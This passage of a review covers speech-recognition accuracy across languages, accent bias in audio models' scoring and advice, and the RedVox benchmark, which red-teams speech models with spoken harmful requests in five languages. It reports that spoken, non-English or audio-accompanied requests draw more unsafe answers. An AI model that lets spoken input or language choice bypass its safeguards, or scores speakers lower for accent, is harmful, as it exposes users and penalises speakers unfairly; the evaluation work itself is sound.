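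Keren and colleagues also tested how much a model's accuracy depends on training with data from the same source as the test. They trained a smaller model on seven collections, then retrained it without one of them and tested it on the one left out. Without FLEURS in training, the character error rate on FLEURS rose from 12 to 21 percent. The rate rose from 20 to 33 percent for Common Voice, but only from 3.3 to 4.3 percent for a collection of audiobooks. Scores on sources used in training therefore tend to overstate how well a model will do on new recordings.

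Even so, Omnilingual's average character error rate was 5.6 percent on the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper also covers, compared with 22.6 percent for Whisper Large v3. Omnilingual did better in 65 of the 81. Whisper's average is high partly because it transcribes many of the languages it nominally supports very badly.

People can also add a language the model wasn't trained on by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. In a test on 32 languages left out of training, the character error rate was 14.4 percent with ten examples, compared with 26.3 percent for the best model without examples. In German, one of the 32, a model without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". The version with examples wrote "was komt als nächstes", missing only one letter.

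On Voice of India, which is a more independent test because its core recordings are private, Omnilingual's word error rate ranged from 13.7 percent in Hindi to 72.6 percent in Odia. It beat GPT-4o Transcribe in all 15 languages except Odia, but was far behind Sarvam and Google. A single model for 1,600 languages is evidently much better than having no system, but it is often a poor substitute for one that focuses on fewer languages.

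### African languages

Muchai and colleagues compared 52 models that anyone can download. Eleven of them, nine versions of Omnilingual and two of MMS, had median word error rates of 32 to 54 percent. The other 41 all had medians of at least 96 percent, including Whisper Large v3 at 98 percent. Nineteen of the models were built only for English, so their high error rates are unsurprising, but Whisper's listed languages include Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa and several other African languages.

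All eleven come from Meta. MMS also did badly on some English accents in the tests by Metzger and colleagues, including that of Nkore speakers from Uganda. For a Ugandan customer-service line, the best free model for local languages might therefore be a bad choice for local English.

Omnilingual's lead is probably smaller on unfamiliar recordings. All six collections in PazaBench come from sources that Keren and colleagues list as training data. Most of the collections keep test recordings separate from training ones. But the collection of Nigerian conversations, which supplies more than a quarter of the test, had no official split between training and test recordings, so Muchai and colleagues drew their own sample from the whole collection. Omnilingual may have trained on some of the recordings in that sample. The gap between 34 and 98 percent is too large for this overlap to explain fully,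 but 34 percent is probably optimistic.

In some languages, a word error rate makes a system look worse than it is. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 79 percent for Yoruba, in which a syllable's pitch, or tone, can change a word's meaning. The character error rate was 31 percent, and only 15 percent of the individual features of each sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, were wrong. Much of the output was nearly right, and tone was the hardest part. A Yoruba speaker might be able to work out what such a transcript means, but a keyword search would miss most of the keywords.

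Arabic had the highest character error rate of the 39 languages, with a median above 90 percent across all the models, although far more recorded speech exists for it than for most of the others. Muchai and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of its script. The English-only models contribute to the figure because they write in the Latin alphabet and can't get Arabic letters right. PazaBench also treats Arabic as one language, so a Moroccan and an Egyptian speaker count towards the same score, even though they may have trouble understanding each other. As with Hindi and Bhojpuri, only separate results for each dialect would show whose speech the models get wrong.

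### Newer systems, and whether the gap is technical

Several developers have released better systems since the first Voice of India results in April 2026. The next table gives Josh Talks's published error rates from August, in percent. These can't be compared with the April figures, because most systems that appear in both have lower error rates in August. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for Tamil, for instance, fell from 15.7 to 11.7 percent.

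| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Maithili | Tamil | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic Transcribe Core | 3.5 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Saaras v3 (Sarvam) | 3.8 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 4.7 | 15.3 | 20.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT Realtime (OpenAI) | 10.3 | 31.2 | not scored | 23.6 | 37.6 |

Indic Transcribe and Saaras v3 were below 20 percent in all 15 languages. Indic Transcribe is an open model from Bodhan AI, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, made with NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat (Free Press Journal, *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models*, 2026). AI4Bharat also helped build the benchmark, so Indic Transcribe's first place needs independent confirmation. Saaras v3's strong results fit its maker Sarvam's claims about other tests, reported in *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks,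 says Sarvam AI* (Shivam, 2026). Another Indian lab, Chariot, announced in October that its model beats Google and ElevenLabs in ten languages, but *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (Odisha Diary, 2026) gives only the company's account.

These results suggest that current technology can handle Tamil and Maithili. On the same phone calls, a start-up's system gets 9 percent of Tamil words wrong and OpenAI's gets 24 percent. Google's general-purpose model does well in most of the languages, so a developer does not have to specialize in India. Josh Talks argues that once a model has learned a language broadly, further gains come from recording people in the districts where it fails, not from a better design.

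Some improvements don't need new recordings. Adalat AI's *Vividh-ASR* describes a 244-million-parameter version of Whisper that makes fewer errors in Hindi and Malayalam than public models up to six times its size. Most of the gain came from letting each training step change the model more than usual. The largest gaps for languages with tens of millions of speakers therefore seem to result mostly from developers' priorities.

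Developers' priorities don't fully explain the differences in error rates. Indic Transcribe's developers care about Malayalam as much as anyone, but its error rate is three times as high for Malayalam as for Hindi. Malayalam builds long words out of many parts, and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error. The benchmark's Malayalam recordings contain about 83,000 different words, compared with 26,000 in a similar amount of Hindi. Part of the gap would probably remain even with equal training data for both languages. Bhojpuri is close to Hindi in structure, so a lack of suitable recordings is a likelier cause of its errors.

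Progress is slower for languages with little recorded speech, even when researchers prioritize them. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, which has millions of speakers in West Africa, and trained Whisper on it, but the model still got 38 percent of words wrong. The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) trained four models on between 1 and 400 hours of speech in 13 languages and found that MMS and W2v-BERT did best with very little data, while XLS-R gained more as the hours increased.

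Money only partly solves the problem of transcribing the smallest languages. In Meta's project, some fluent speakers weren't comfortable writing their language, and some had no device that could display its script. Typists had to transcribe for them, or staff digitized handwritten notes later, and each extra step added mistakes to the model's training text.

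## How audio models score and answer speakers with different accents

A speech system can transcribe two people equally well and still produce worse results for one of them. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) examines AI models that screen people in the UK for cognitive decline by their speech. Off-the-shelf speech recognizers made about as many errors for multilingual people as for people who spoke only English, but the screening models wrongly flagged multilingual people more often. The models also overstated decline more often in people with a South Yorkshire accent.

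He, Qi and colleagues warn in *The Model Hears You* that audio language models add a further risk, because direct speech input preserves cues to the speaker's identity that a system could misuse. The risk matters most where software judges people. Some companies already use AI to score interview answers, and schools use it for oral reading tests, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025).

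### Identical scripts, different scores

The most direct test is *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented in October 2026. Four audio models scored recordings of identical scripts in five accents, rating each from one to seven for delivery and for content. The researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers.

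An examiner may reasonably give a lower delivery score to speech that is hard to follow, but that doesn't justify a lower content score for the same words. The delivery scores are also questionable, because the models described speakers as hard to understand while transcribing them well. A human listener might still find the speech difficult, but the good transcription makes it unlikely that the models gave low ratings because they had missed the words. Many Nigerians grow up speaking English, so a penalty on their accent doesn't only affect learners.

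People react to accents too. "Public Speakers with Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement", a paper described in ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), examines how audiences respond to identical messages in different accents. Models could plausibly learn the same reactions from human ratings or writing, but a gap in scores isn't enough to identify its source.

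In a video interview, the speaker's face may also affect the model's output. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired the same recordings of native speakers with different faces and had models rate the speakers' language proficiency. They tested English and Korean, and report that the bias differed between the two.

### Answers to everyday questions

To test whether accent affects the help people get from an assistant, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three audio models 40 questions in cloned voices, one male and one female for each of six accents. They asked every question in each voice with and without hesitations, which gave 2,880 answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated each answer from 1 to 5, with no information about the speaker.

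In these single ratings, accent explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in helpfulness, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.33).

The same judge then compared answers two at a time. Answers to speakers with Eastern European accents did worst, winning 31.6 percent of their comparisons. This figure exaggerates the gap because it includes ties in the total. Out of about 450 comparisons, these answers won 142, lost 192 and tied the rest. Without the ties, they won 42.5 percent, where equal treatment would give 50 percent.

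The imbalance between wins and losses is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but there are two reasons to discount it. One of the six accents has to come last, and chance will exaggerate how far behind it is. The researchers also used the single ratings to choose the scenarios for this stage, and deliberately included those where the accent gap had been largest.

The human ratings are stronger evidence. Eighteen people saw four answers at a time and picked the most and least helpful. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each accent a "worth" π, so that

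P(raters prefer an answer to accent a over one to accent b) = πₐ / (πₐ + π_b).

Answers to speakers of Mainstream US English had a worth of 0.202, compared with 0.126 for Chinese accents and 0.114 for Eastern European ones. Raters would therefore prefer an answer to an American voice over one to an Eastern European voice about 64 percent of the time. But Indian English had the highest worth, 0.249, and Southern British English came fourth, so the models weren't simply favouring prestigious accents.

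In the single ratings, Eastern European women had the lowest average, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for Southern British women. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues interpret this as accent and gender combining to produce a larger disadvantage. However, each combination of accent and gender came from one source speaker, so the average for Eastern European women is based on one cloned voice. The researchers acknowledge that something particular to that voice, or a flaw in the cloning, could have caused the low scores.

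Low-rated answers were mostly vague rather than rude, and were about half as long as high-rated ones. All but four of the 879 low-rated answers came from the two weaker models. LFM2-Audio had the widest accent gap, 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European voices. Its word error rate was 57 percent on the Eastern European voices and 15 percent on the Southern British ones. Some of those errors occurred because it answered the question instead of transcribing it, but mishearing may still explain part of its accent gap. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model, transcribed all the accents well and had a gap of only 0.14 points.

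### Real voices and open-ended tasks

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of cloned voices by using the Speech Accent Archive's recordings of 406 people from six first-language groups. For each speaker, twelve audio models suggested hobbies, wrote a story about an imaginary person, cast the speaker in a show, profiled them as a luxury shopper and assessed them as a job candidate.

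Another language model extracted details from the responses, such as the hobby or the recommended pay. A human checker agreed with 97 percent of a sample. For each type of detail, Lin and colleagues measured how far the groups' answers differed:

TVD = average over groups g of ½ Σᵥ |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|

P_g(v) is the share of group g's answers with the value v, and P̄(v) is the average share across groups. The result is rescaled so that 0 means identical answers and 100 means no overlap. If a model suggested cooking to 60 percent of Korean speakers and 40 percent of French speakers, and hiking to the rest of both groups, the score for those two groups would be 20.

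They repeated the test using 400 sentences read by all 24 speakers in L2-Arctic, who have a partly different set of first languages. The table gives the average score across the 12 models and the number of models with a statistically significant accent effect.

| Task | Score, 406 speakers | Models with an effect | Score, 24 speakers | Models with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby advice | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
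| Luxury shopping | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Casting | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Candidate review | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

Models that scored high on one collection tended to score high on the other (ρ = 0.76), so the accent effects are unlikely to come from a few odd recordings.

The averages reflect chance differences between small groups as well as any bias. The larger set of speakers supplied only about 68 answers per accent for each task, so Qwen2.5-Omni-3B could score 14.2 on hobby advice without a significant effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest score on that task, 22.5, but its effect wasn't significant on the second collection.

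The low scores for candidate review are weak evidence of fairness. Most models gave almost everyone medium competence and average pay, and Lin and colleagues warn that a stock answer can produce a low score even if the model isn't fair. The recordings also gave the models little basis for judging a candidate, because they came from the Speech Accent Archive, where speakers read a short passage about fetching things from a shop instead of answering interview questions. So the result doesn't contradict the University of Washington study, where the models had something to score.

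VIBE shows that answers varied with the accent, but its accent test included no native speakers, so it also can't show that speakers with foreign accents got worse answers than native speakers did. Suggesting different hobbies to Korean and French speakers is stereotyping, but it does less damage than a lower interview score.

### Questions with a right answer

Accent seems to matter less when a question has a fixed answer. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 multiple-choice questions, which they turned into synthetic speech in English, Chinese and Korean. They varied the accent, the gender of the voice and the order of the options, which gave 28 versions of each question.

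With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 to 82 percent of the English questions correctly, whether the voice was American, British or Indian. Its accuracy was 63 to 67 percent in Chinese and 62 to 64 percent in Korean. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 6.75 percentage points. A test that compared only accents would have missed these larger problems with language and option order.

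Wei and colleagues also measured how scattered the model's answers to a question were, using

H = −Σ p(o) log₄ p(o),

where p(o) is the share of answers that chose option o. H is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it spreads its choices evenly over all four. The average difference in H between accents was 0.060 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.101 between the two option orders.

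Even so, the models sometimes answered the same question differently when the accent changed. Their agreement with themselves across accents was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these changes roughly cancelled out in the English accuracy figures, so "instability" describes them better than "bias". They could still inconvenience a caller who gets a wrong answer.

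*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested audio models for stereotyping. Synthetic American and British voices described situations involving people from different social groups. The models then answered questions about those people, including some that the description didn't give enough information to answer. Switching between the accents changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score by up to 5.2 percentage points and Qwen2-Audio's by up to 2.9. LLaMA-Omni's largest change was on questions about physical appearance.

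Choi and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-Omni is sensitive to the speaker's voice and Qwen2-Audio is stable. The contrast is clearer for gender, where the largest shifts were 7.3 points for LLaMA-Omni and 3.3 for Qwen2-Audio. Their statistical results are hard to interpret because they label some very large chi-square values as non-significant. They attribute the contrast to how each model processes sound, but before the test they had expected Qwen2-Audio's design to let the voice influence its answers more.

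VoiceBBQ is weak evidence of how models treat people with stigmatized accents, because both of its accents are prestigious and the voice belongs to a narrator rather than to someone the model is judging.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the task. When a model scores a speaker's delivery, it is judging the voice itself. When it gives advice, the voice matters only if it changes what the model writes about another topic. A factual question leaves even less room for an effect, since a capable model will usually give the right answer to anyone it understands.

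This would also reconcile the University of Washington results with evidence that commercial systems make too little use of the voice. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) quotes a study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou of four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The systems ended calls with crying people who insisted that nothing was wrong, and approved wire transfers that callers had authorized in frightened voices. A system could disregard the fear in a caller's voice when approving a transfer and still give a speaker a lower score for an accent when asked to rate delivery.

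The rating method also affects which differences a test can detect. Single ratings on a five-point scale can hide small differences, especially when most answers get a 3, as they did in the tests by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues. Paired comparisons are good for detecting small differences but don't measure their size, so they are poor for deciding whether unequal treatment matters. If every answer to one accent were very slightly worse, a perfectly sensitive judge would prefer the other answer every time, even though users might never notice the difference.

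Results can also depend on the judge. People and Gemini both rated 44 sets of answers and agreed on the worst answer in 61 percent of them, compared with 25 percent by chance. Gemini ranked the accents broadly as people did but found smaller differences between them. It read only the text, so the accent couldn't influence it directly. A study of scoring doesn't need a second model as judge, because the scores are the behaviour being tested.

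Synthetic voices let researchers hold the words and recording conditions constant, but they can introduce other differences, such as pitch. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) examined two commercial voice generators and found that listeners rated low-pitched voices 0.31 points lower for quality than high-pitched ones. When listeners identified the accent correctly, their ratings for other accents did not differ significantly from those for the American one. Researchers who test only one voice per accent could therefore mistake an effect of pitch for an effect of accent.

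A synthetic accent may also sound less natural. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) reports that listeners rated real speech as equally natural whether or not they shared the speaker's accent, but rated their own accent as more natural once the comparison included synthetic speech. The suggested reason is that most voice generators were trained mainly on US English, so their output sounds more natural to American listeners. An audio model that gives a synthetic Nigerian voice a low score might be reacting to the accent or to the quality of the imitation, so checking with human speakers is valuable.

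As a check, Wei and colleagues cloned the voices of three real speakers, one for each English accent. The accent effect barely changed for most of the five models they compared, but for Google's Gemma 3n E2B it fell from 0.125 to 0.027. The choice of voices can evidently make the same model look sensitive to accents or almost unaffected by them.

Real recordings have other problems, since speakers differ in age, fluency and microphone as well as accent. Using many speakers reduces the influence of any one of them, and VIBE, with 406 speakers, is the strongest of the tests of everyday answers in this respect. But having many speakers doesn't help if, say, most of the Arabic speakers had poor microphones. Most of the models in VIBE and in Wei and colleagues' tests are small or old by late 2026, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models within a family were less sensitive to accent.

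### Whether scoring a transcript would be fairer

An employer could avoid scoring the voice itself by transcribing an interview and scoring the text. Wei and colleagues tested a version of this by having two models transcribe each question before answering it, and both models' answers became more consistent across accents. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step also raised its agreement across accents, by about 20 percent.

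Transcripts keep some features that identify a speaker. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports a study that found language models can associate written dialects with stereotypes. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used 100 pairs of interview questions and answers and found that models gave lower hiring scores to candidates who hedged, even when the content was equally good. A candidate who says "I think we cut costs by a tenth" could score lower than one who leaves out "I think".

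AI scoring of written exam essays shows a related pattern, even though no voice is involved. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compared essays from the TOEFL English exam within three proficiency bands set by the exam's owner, ETS. In every band, the AI scorer gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. Proficiency still varies somewhat within each band, so some of the difference in marks may reflect real differences in proficiency. But the first languages ranked in nearly the same order in all three bands, which suggests a consistent offset rather than random error.

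Scoring transcripts also brings back recognition errors, which affect some accents more than others. A checked transcript is probably still the safer choice for an employer who wants to assess only what candidates said. A speaking exam needs the recording, because pronunciation is part of what the examiner has to assess.

### How large an effect would matter

A gap that is trivial in a chat can be serious in a competition. Suppose two groups of candidates are equally good and their interview scores follow a normal distribution, but the software takes a fixed amount off everyone in one group. If the cutoff admits a share s of the other group, the share of the penalized group that passes is

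1 − Φ(z + d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z is the cutoff that admits s, and d is the penalty in standard deviations. The table shows the results for three cutoffs.

| Penalty | Cutoff admits 50% | Cutoff admits 20% | Cutoff admits 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 42% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 9% | 1.6% |

If scores on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, the penalty in the middle row would be 0.2 points. Nobody would notice that in a single interview, but it would cut a candidate's chance of reaching the top fifth by a quarter. A given penalty matters more when the job is more selective. In hiring, an average accent gap of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore large enough to worry about.

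If many employers used the same audio model, a candidate whose accent it penalized would face that penalty at each of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They measured race, not accent. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the outcomes met the US legal standard for adverse impact on their group. This pattern disappeared when earlier researchers pooled all the positions. More applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions had been independent.

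A language exam usually has a fixed pass mark, so the penalty matters most to people near it. If half the test-takers would otherwise pass, a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would wrongly fail about 8 in every 100 people in the affected group. That is a serious error for someone who needs the certificate for a visa or a university place.

Adding more questions to the exam would reduce random scoring errors but not a consistent bias against an accent. If the scorer makes a random error of about 0.5 points on each task, averaging 25 independent tasks reduces the error to 0.1 points. But if it also takes off 0.2 points for an accent every time, the average is still 0.2 points too low. An exam can therefore give nearly the same result on a retake and still be unfair to speakers with that accent.

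Exam boards can check scoring software for accent bias by comparing its scores with those of several trained examiners for the same recordings, and looking for a gap that depends on the speaker's first language. This is better than requiring equal average scores for every first language, because the groups may differ in how well they speak English. Examiners can have accent biases too, so agreement with them would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the software is fair.

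## Safety testing of speech models outside English

Few developers publish evidence that their speech models refuse harmful requests in any language except English. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the RedVox benchmark, reviewed the documentation for 38 models that take in speech and answer open-ended requests. Eleven had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested, and eight of these were tested only in English. Another three had documentation that mentioned safety tests without naming a language. The other 24 had no documented safety evaluation.

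The three exceptions, 8 percent of the total, are SeaLLMs-Audio (English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese), Raon Speech (English and Korean) and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Microsoft tested the most languages, using spoken requests in English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, but it hasn't released the test data, so nobody else can repeat the tests. None of the three covers an African language.

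Some developers may test more than they report. For Google's Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, the survey found safety tests with text and image input but none with speech.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an accent test in which the company turned written test conversations into synthetic speech, using 27 English voice samples from a wide range of countries and three of its own stock voices. OpenAI found no variation across these voices in whether the model refused. This is reassuring but limited, because 27 samples spread over many countries leave only one or two speakers for most accents, so the test could easily miss a problem with one accent. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, also probed the model, but the card doesn't break down the refusal results by language.

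Some of GPT-4o's safeguards depended on transcription, including a filter that checked a transcript of what the user and the model said and blocked certain harmful content. Such a filter can only catch harmful speech that is transcribed correctly, so it may protect people less well in languages that the software transcribes badly. OpenAI warned that its checks on the model's voice might cut off conversations unnecessarily when people weren't speaking English.

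Current documents contain little more information about languages. In its May 2026 announcement of GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI says that automatic classifiers monitor conversations and can stop them, but doesn't say which languages or accents it tested the classifiers on. The GPT-Live system card doesn't break down its results by language either.

### The same imbalance in research on text

Speech developers can't borrow much from safety research on text, because it also focuses mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English appeared in almost ten times as many papers as Chinese, the second most studied language. Half of the English-only papers didn't name the language studied, while every paper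 on other languages did.

Yong and colleagues say that the gap is widening, and in absolute terms it is. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that covered another language was 14 percent in 2020, when there were only seven papers in total, and 23 percent in 2024. The imbalance has persisted, but it hasn't clearly worsened proportionally.

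In a broader search with similar results, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) classified 189 of 207 safety studies as English-only or English-dominant (*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*). They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed some work in other languages.

Average scores can also hide failures in individual languages. Yong and colleagues revisited an earlier test of older models in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but it scored 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, while PaLM-2 scored at least 70.1 in every language. A third model, Vicuna, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali.

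### How RedVox works

RedVox uses recordings of real people making harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took 350 requests about crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content and self-harm from one multilingual text benchmark, and 181 stereotypes from another. They used all of them in English and half in each of the other languages.
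2. Fifty-two volunteers from research institutions corrected the wording and prepared two versions of each request. In the spoken version, the volunteer read the harmful part aloud and typed a short question to go with it. For example, a volunteer might say "Women are not as logical as men" and type a question asking whether this is true.
3. In the written version, the whole request was typed, and the researchers attached a sound clip containing silence, background noise or a babble of voices. They also tested the typed request with no audio.
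4. They gave the requests to eight models, three of them commercial and five free to download.

The main results cover 26 voices, because only half of the volunteers agreed to release their recordings. The models ranked in almost the same order on the full set of recordings (ρ = 0.98). However, French and Spanish have only three voices each among the 26.

Each answer received one of four ratings:

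- **Safe:** the model understood the request and discouraged it.
- **Safe by accident:** the model misunderstood the request and gave a harmless answer to something else.
- **Controversial:** the answer was neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.
- **Unsafe:** the model helped with the request or endorsed the stereotype.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model rated the answers. To check its ratings, native speakers rated 250 of the answers, 50 in each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the final human ratings was 0.72. Agreement between the human raters was 0.65, so the task is partly subjective.

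The judge also labeled too few answers unsafe. Its published accuracy figures imply that people rated 51 of the 250 answers unsafe, while the judge rated only 34 unsafe. It labeled most of the unsafe answers it missed "controversial", and it seldom confused safe answers with unsafe ones. The true rates of unsafe answers are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

### Differences between models and languages

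The judge rated 5.1 percent of answers unsafe in English and 10.0 percent in the other four languages. The share rated controversial differed less, at 10.3 percent in English and 13.0 percent in the others. The human ratings imply a similar gap in unsafe answers, with 6 of 50 in English (12 percent) and 45 of 200 in the other languages (22.5 percent). That sample is too small to be conclusive on its own, but it makes it less likely that the gap comes from the judge.

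The table shows the results for each model in percent. The last two columns are rounded down to whole numbers.

| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 0 | 2 (German) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 4 (French) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 (German) |
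| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 5 (three languages) |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 2 | 8 (Spanish, Italian) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9 | 13.6 | 3.5 | 5 | 19 (Spanish) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 12 | 26 (Spanish) |
| Voxtral | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 | 14 | 28 (Spanish, French) |

Most of the gap between English and other languages comes from the free models. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, gave unsafe answers twice as often in French as in English. The commercial models also tended to give unsafe answers more often outside English, but their rates were low in every language.

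Savoldi and colleagues also used a regression that accounts for differences between requests and between speakers to compare the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one). The odds were 2.3 times as high in Spanish as in English, 2.1 times as high in Italian and 1.9 times as high in French. They were 1.4 times as high in German, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Voxtral's odds were about 30 times those of GPT-Realtime-2, so the choice of model matters much more than the choice among these languages.

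Phi-4-Multimodal did badly even though Microsoft had documented safety tests in all five RedVox languages. A published multilingual evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in those languages, particularly when outsiders can't see the questions.

Most of the controversial answers involved stereotypes. Models often agreed with generalizations that sound harmless or flattering, such as that Germans are hard-working and punctual. People may reasonably disagree about how much harm such an answer does, so the unsafe rate is easier to interpret than the combined rate.

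### Spoken and written requests

Models were more likely to give an unsafe or controversial answer when the harmful part of the request was spoken. Between 10 and 44 percent of answers to spoken requests were unsafe or controversial, depending on the model. The odds of such an answer were 0.38 times as high when the same request was made in writing, without audio.

Adding a sound clip to a written request also made many of the free models less safe, even when the clip was silent. For Voxtral, the share of unsafe or controversial answers rose by up to 20 percentage points. The written words hadn't changed, so mishearing can't explain the rise. It suggests that some models learned to refuse written requests but apply that training less reliably when audio is present.

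OpenAI's test of GPT-4o found a much smaller difference. The model avoided unsafe answers for 95 percent of written requests and 93 percent of similar requests that software read aloud. Refusals learned from text can evidently carry over to speech, at least if the model's developer has worked on this, but RedVox gives good reason not to assume that they will.

Switching from text alone to a spoken request also raised the odds of a bad answer more in other languages than in English, by an extra factor of 1.7 in German, 1.8 in Italian and 1.9 in Spanish. A developer who tested written requests in Spanish and spoken requests in English could miss this problem, which is strongest when the request is spoken in Spanish.

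RedVox doesn't test requests that are entirely spoken, which is how people use a voice assistant. Savoldi and colleagues left them out because models tend to understand spoken instructions less well, which would have produced more irrelevant answers and made the results harder to compare. Each test was also a single request and answer, so the results don't cover long conversations.

### Why answers that are safe by accident matter

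GPT-Realtime-2 drops from first place to third if the 9.9 percent of its answers that were safe by accident don't count as safe. About 86 percent of its answers were safe for the right reason, compared with 88 percent for Qwen3-Omni.

A simple model shows how far misunderstanding can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that a model understands a share c of requests, gives unsafe answers to a share u of those it understands, and is always harmless when it misunderstands. The test will then record an unsafe rate of

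measured rate = c × u.

A model might give unsafe responses to 10 percent of the harmful requests it understands, whatever the language. If it understands 95 percent of requests in one language and 60 percent in another, the measured rates of unsafe responses will be 9.5 and 6 percent. Speakers of the second language will appear to be better protected, and better speech recognition would raise their measured rate towards 10 percent.

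Dividing the unsafe rate by c, the share of requests the model understood, corrects for this. GPT-Realtime-2 understood about 90 percent of requests, so its corrected unsafe rate is 1.1 / 0.90, or about 1.2 percent, still the lowest of the eight models. The correction assumes that the model would have treated the misunderstood requests like the others, which may not be true. Even so, misunderstanding probably explains little of its lead.

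The 9.9 percent matters more to the people speaking. GPT-Realtime-2 was safe by accident in 16 percent of its German answers and 8 percent of its English ones. A caller who mentions suicide and hears a reply about something else gets no help. A model that often misunderstands harmful requests will probably misunderstand ordinary ones too. The test's format may be part of the problem, since people rarely speak half of a request to a voice assistant and type the rest.

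### Accent compared with language

The gap between English and other languages doesn't show that models are less safe for people who speak English with an accent. RedVox allows a limited check, because its full English recordings came from 5 native and 13 proficient non-native speakers. Savoldi and colleagues compared the models' answers to the two groups on a four-step scale: safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe.

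Non-native speakers got significantly worse answers from six of the eight models. The difference was negligible for three of those six, small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium for GPT-Realtime-2 (r = 0.35). Here, r is the chance that a randomly chosen answer to a non-native speaker is worse than one to a native speaker, minus the chance that it is better.

For GPT-Realtime-2, the difference came mainly from answers that were safe by accident. The model seems to have misunderstood non-native speakers more often, rather than being more willing to help them do harm. This is still unequal treatment, but better speech recognition would address it and more refusal training probably wouldn't.

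The comparison included only five native speakers, so one unusual voice could noticeably affect it. The significance tests also treated each answer as independent, so some of the differences may be false positives. The speakers were researchers, so the result may not apply to less fluent people. It also doesn't cover people who grew up speaking Nigerian or Indian English.

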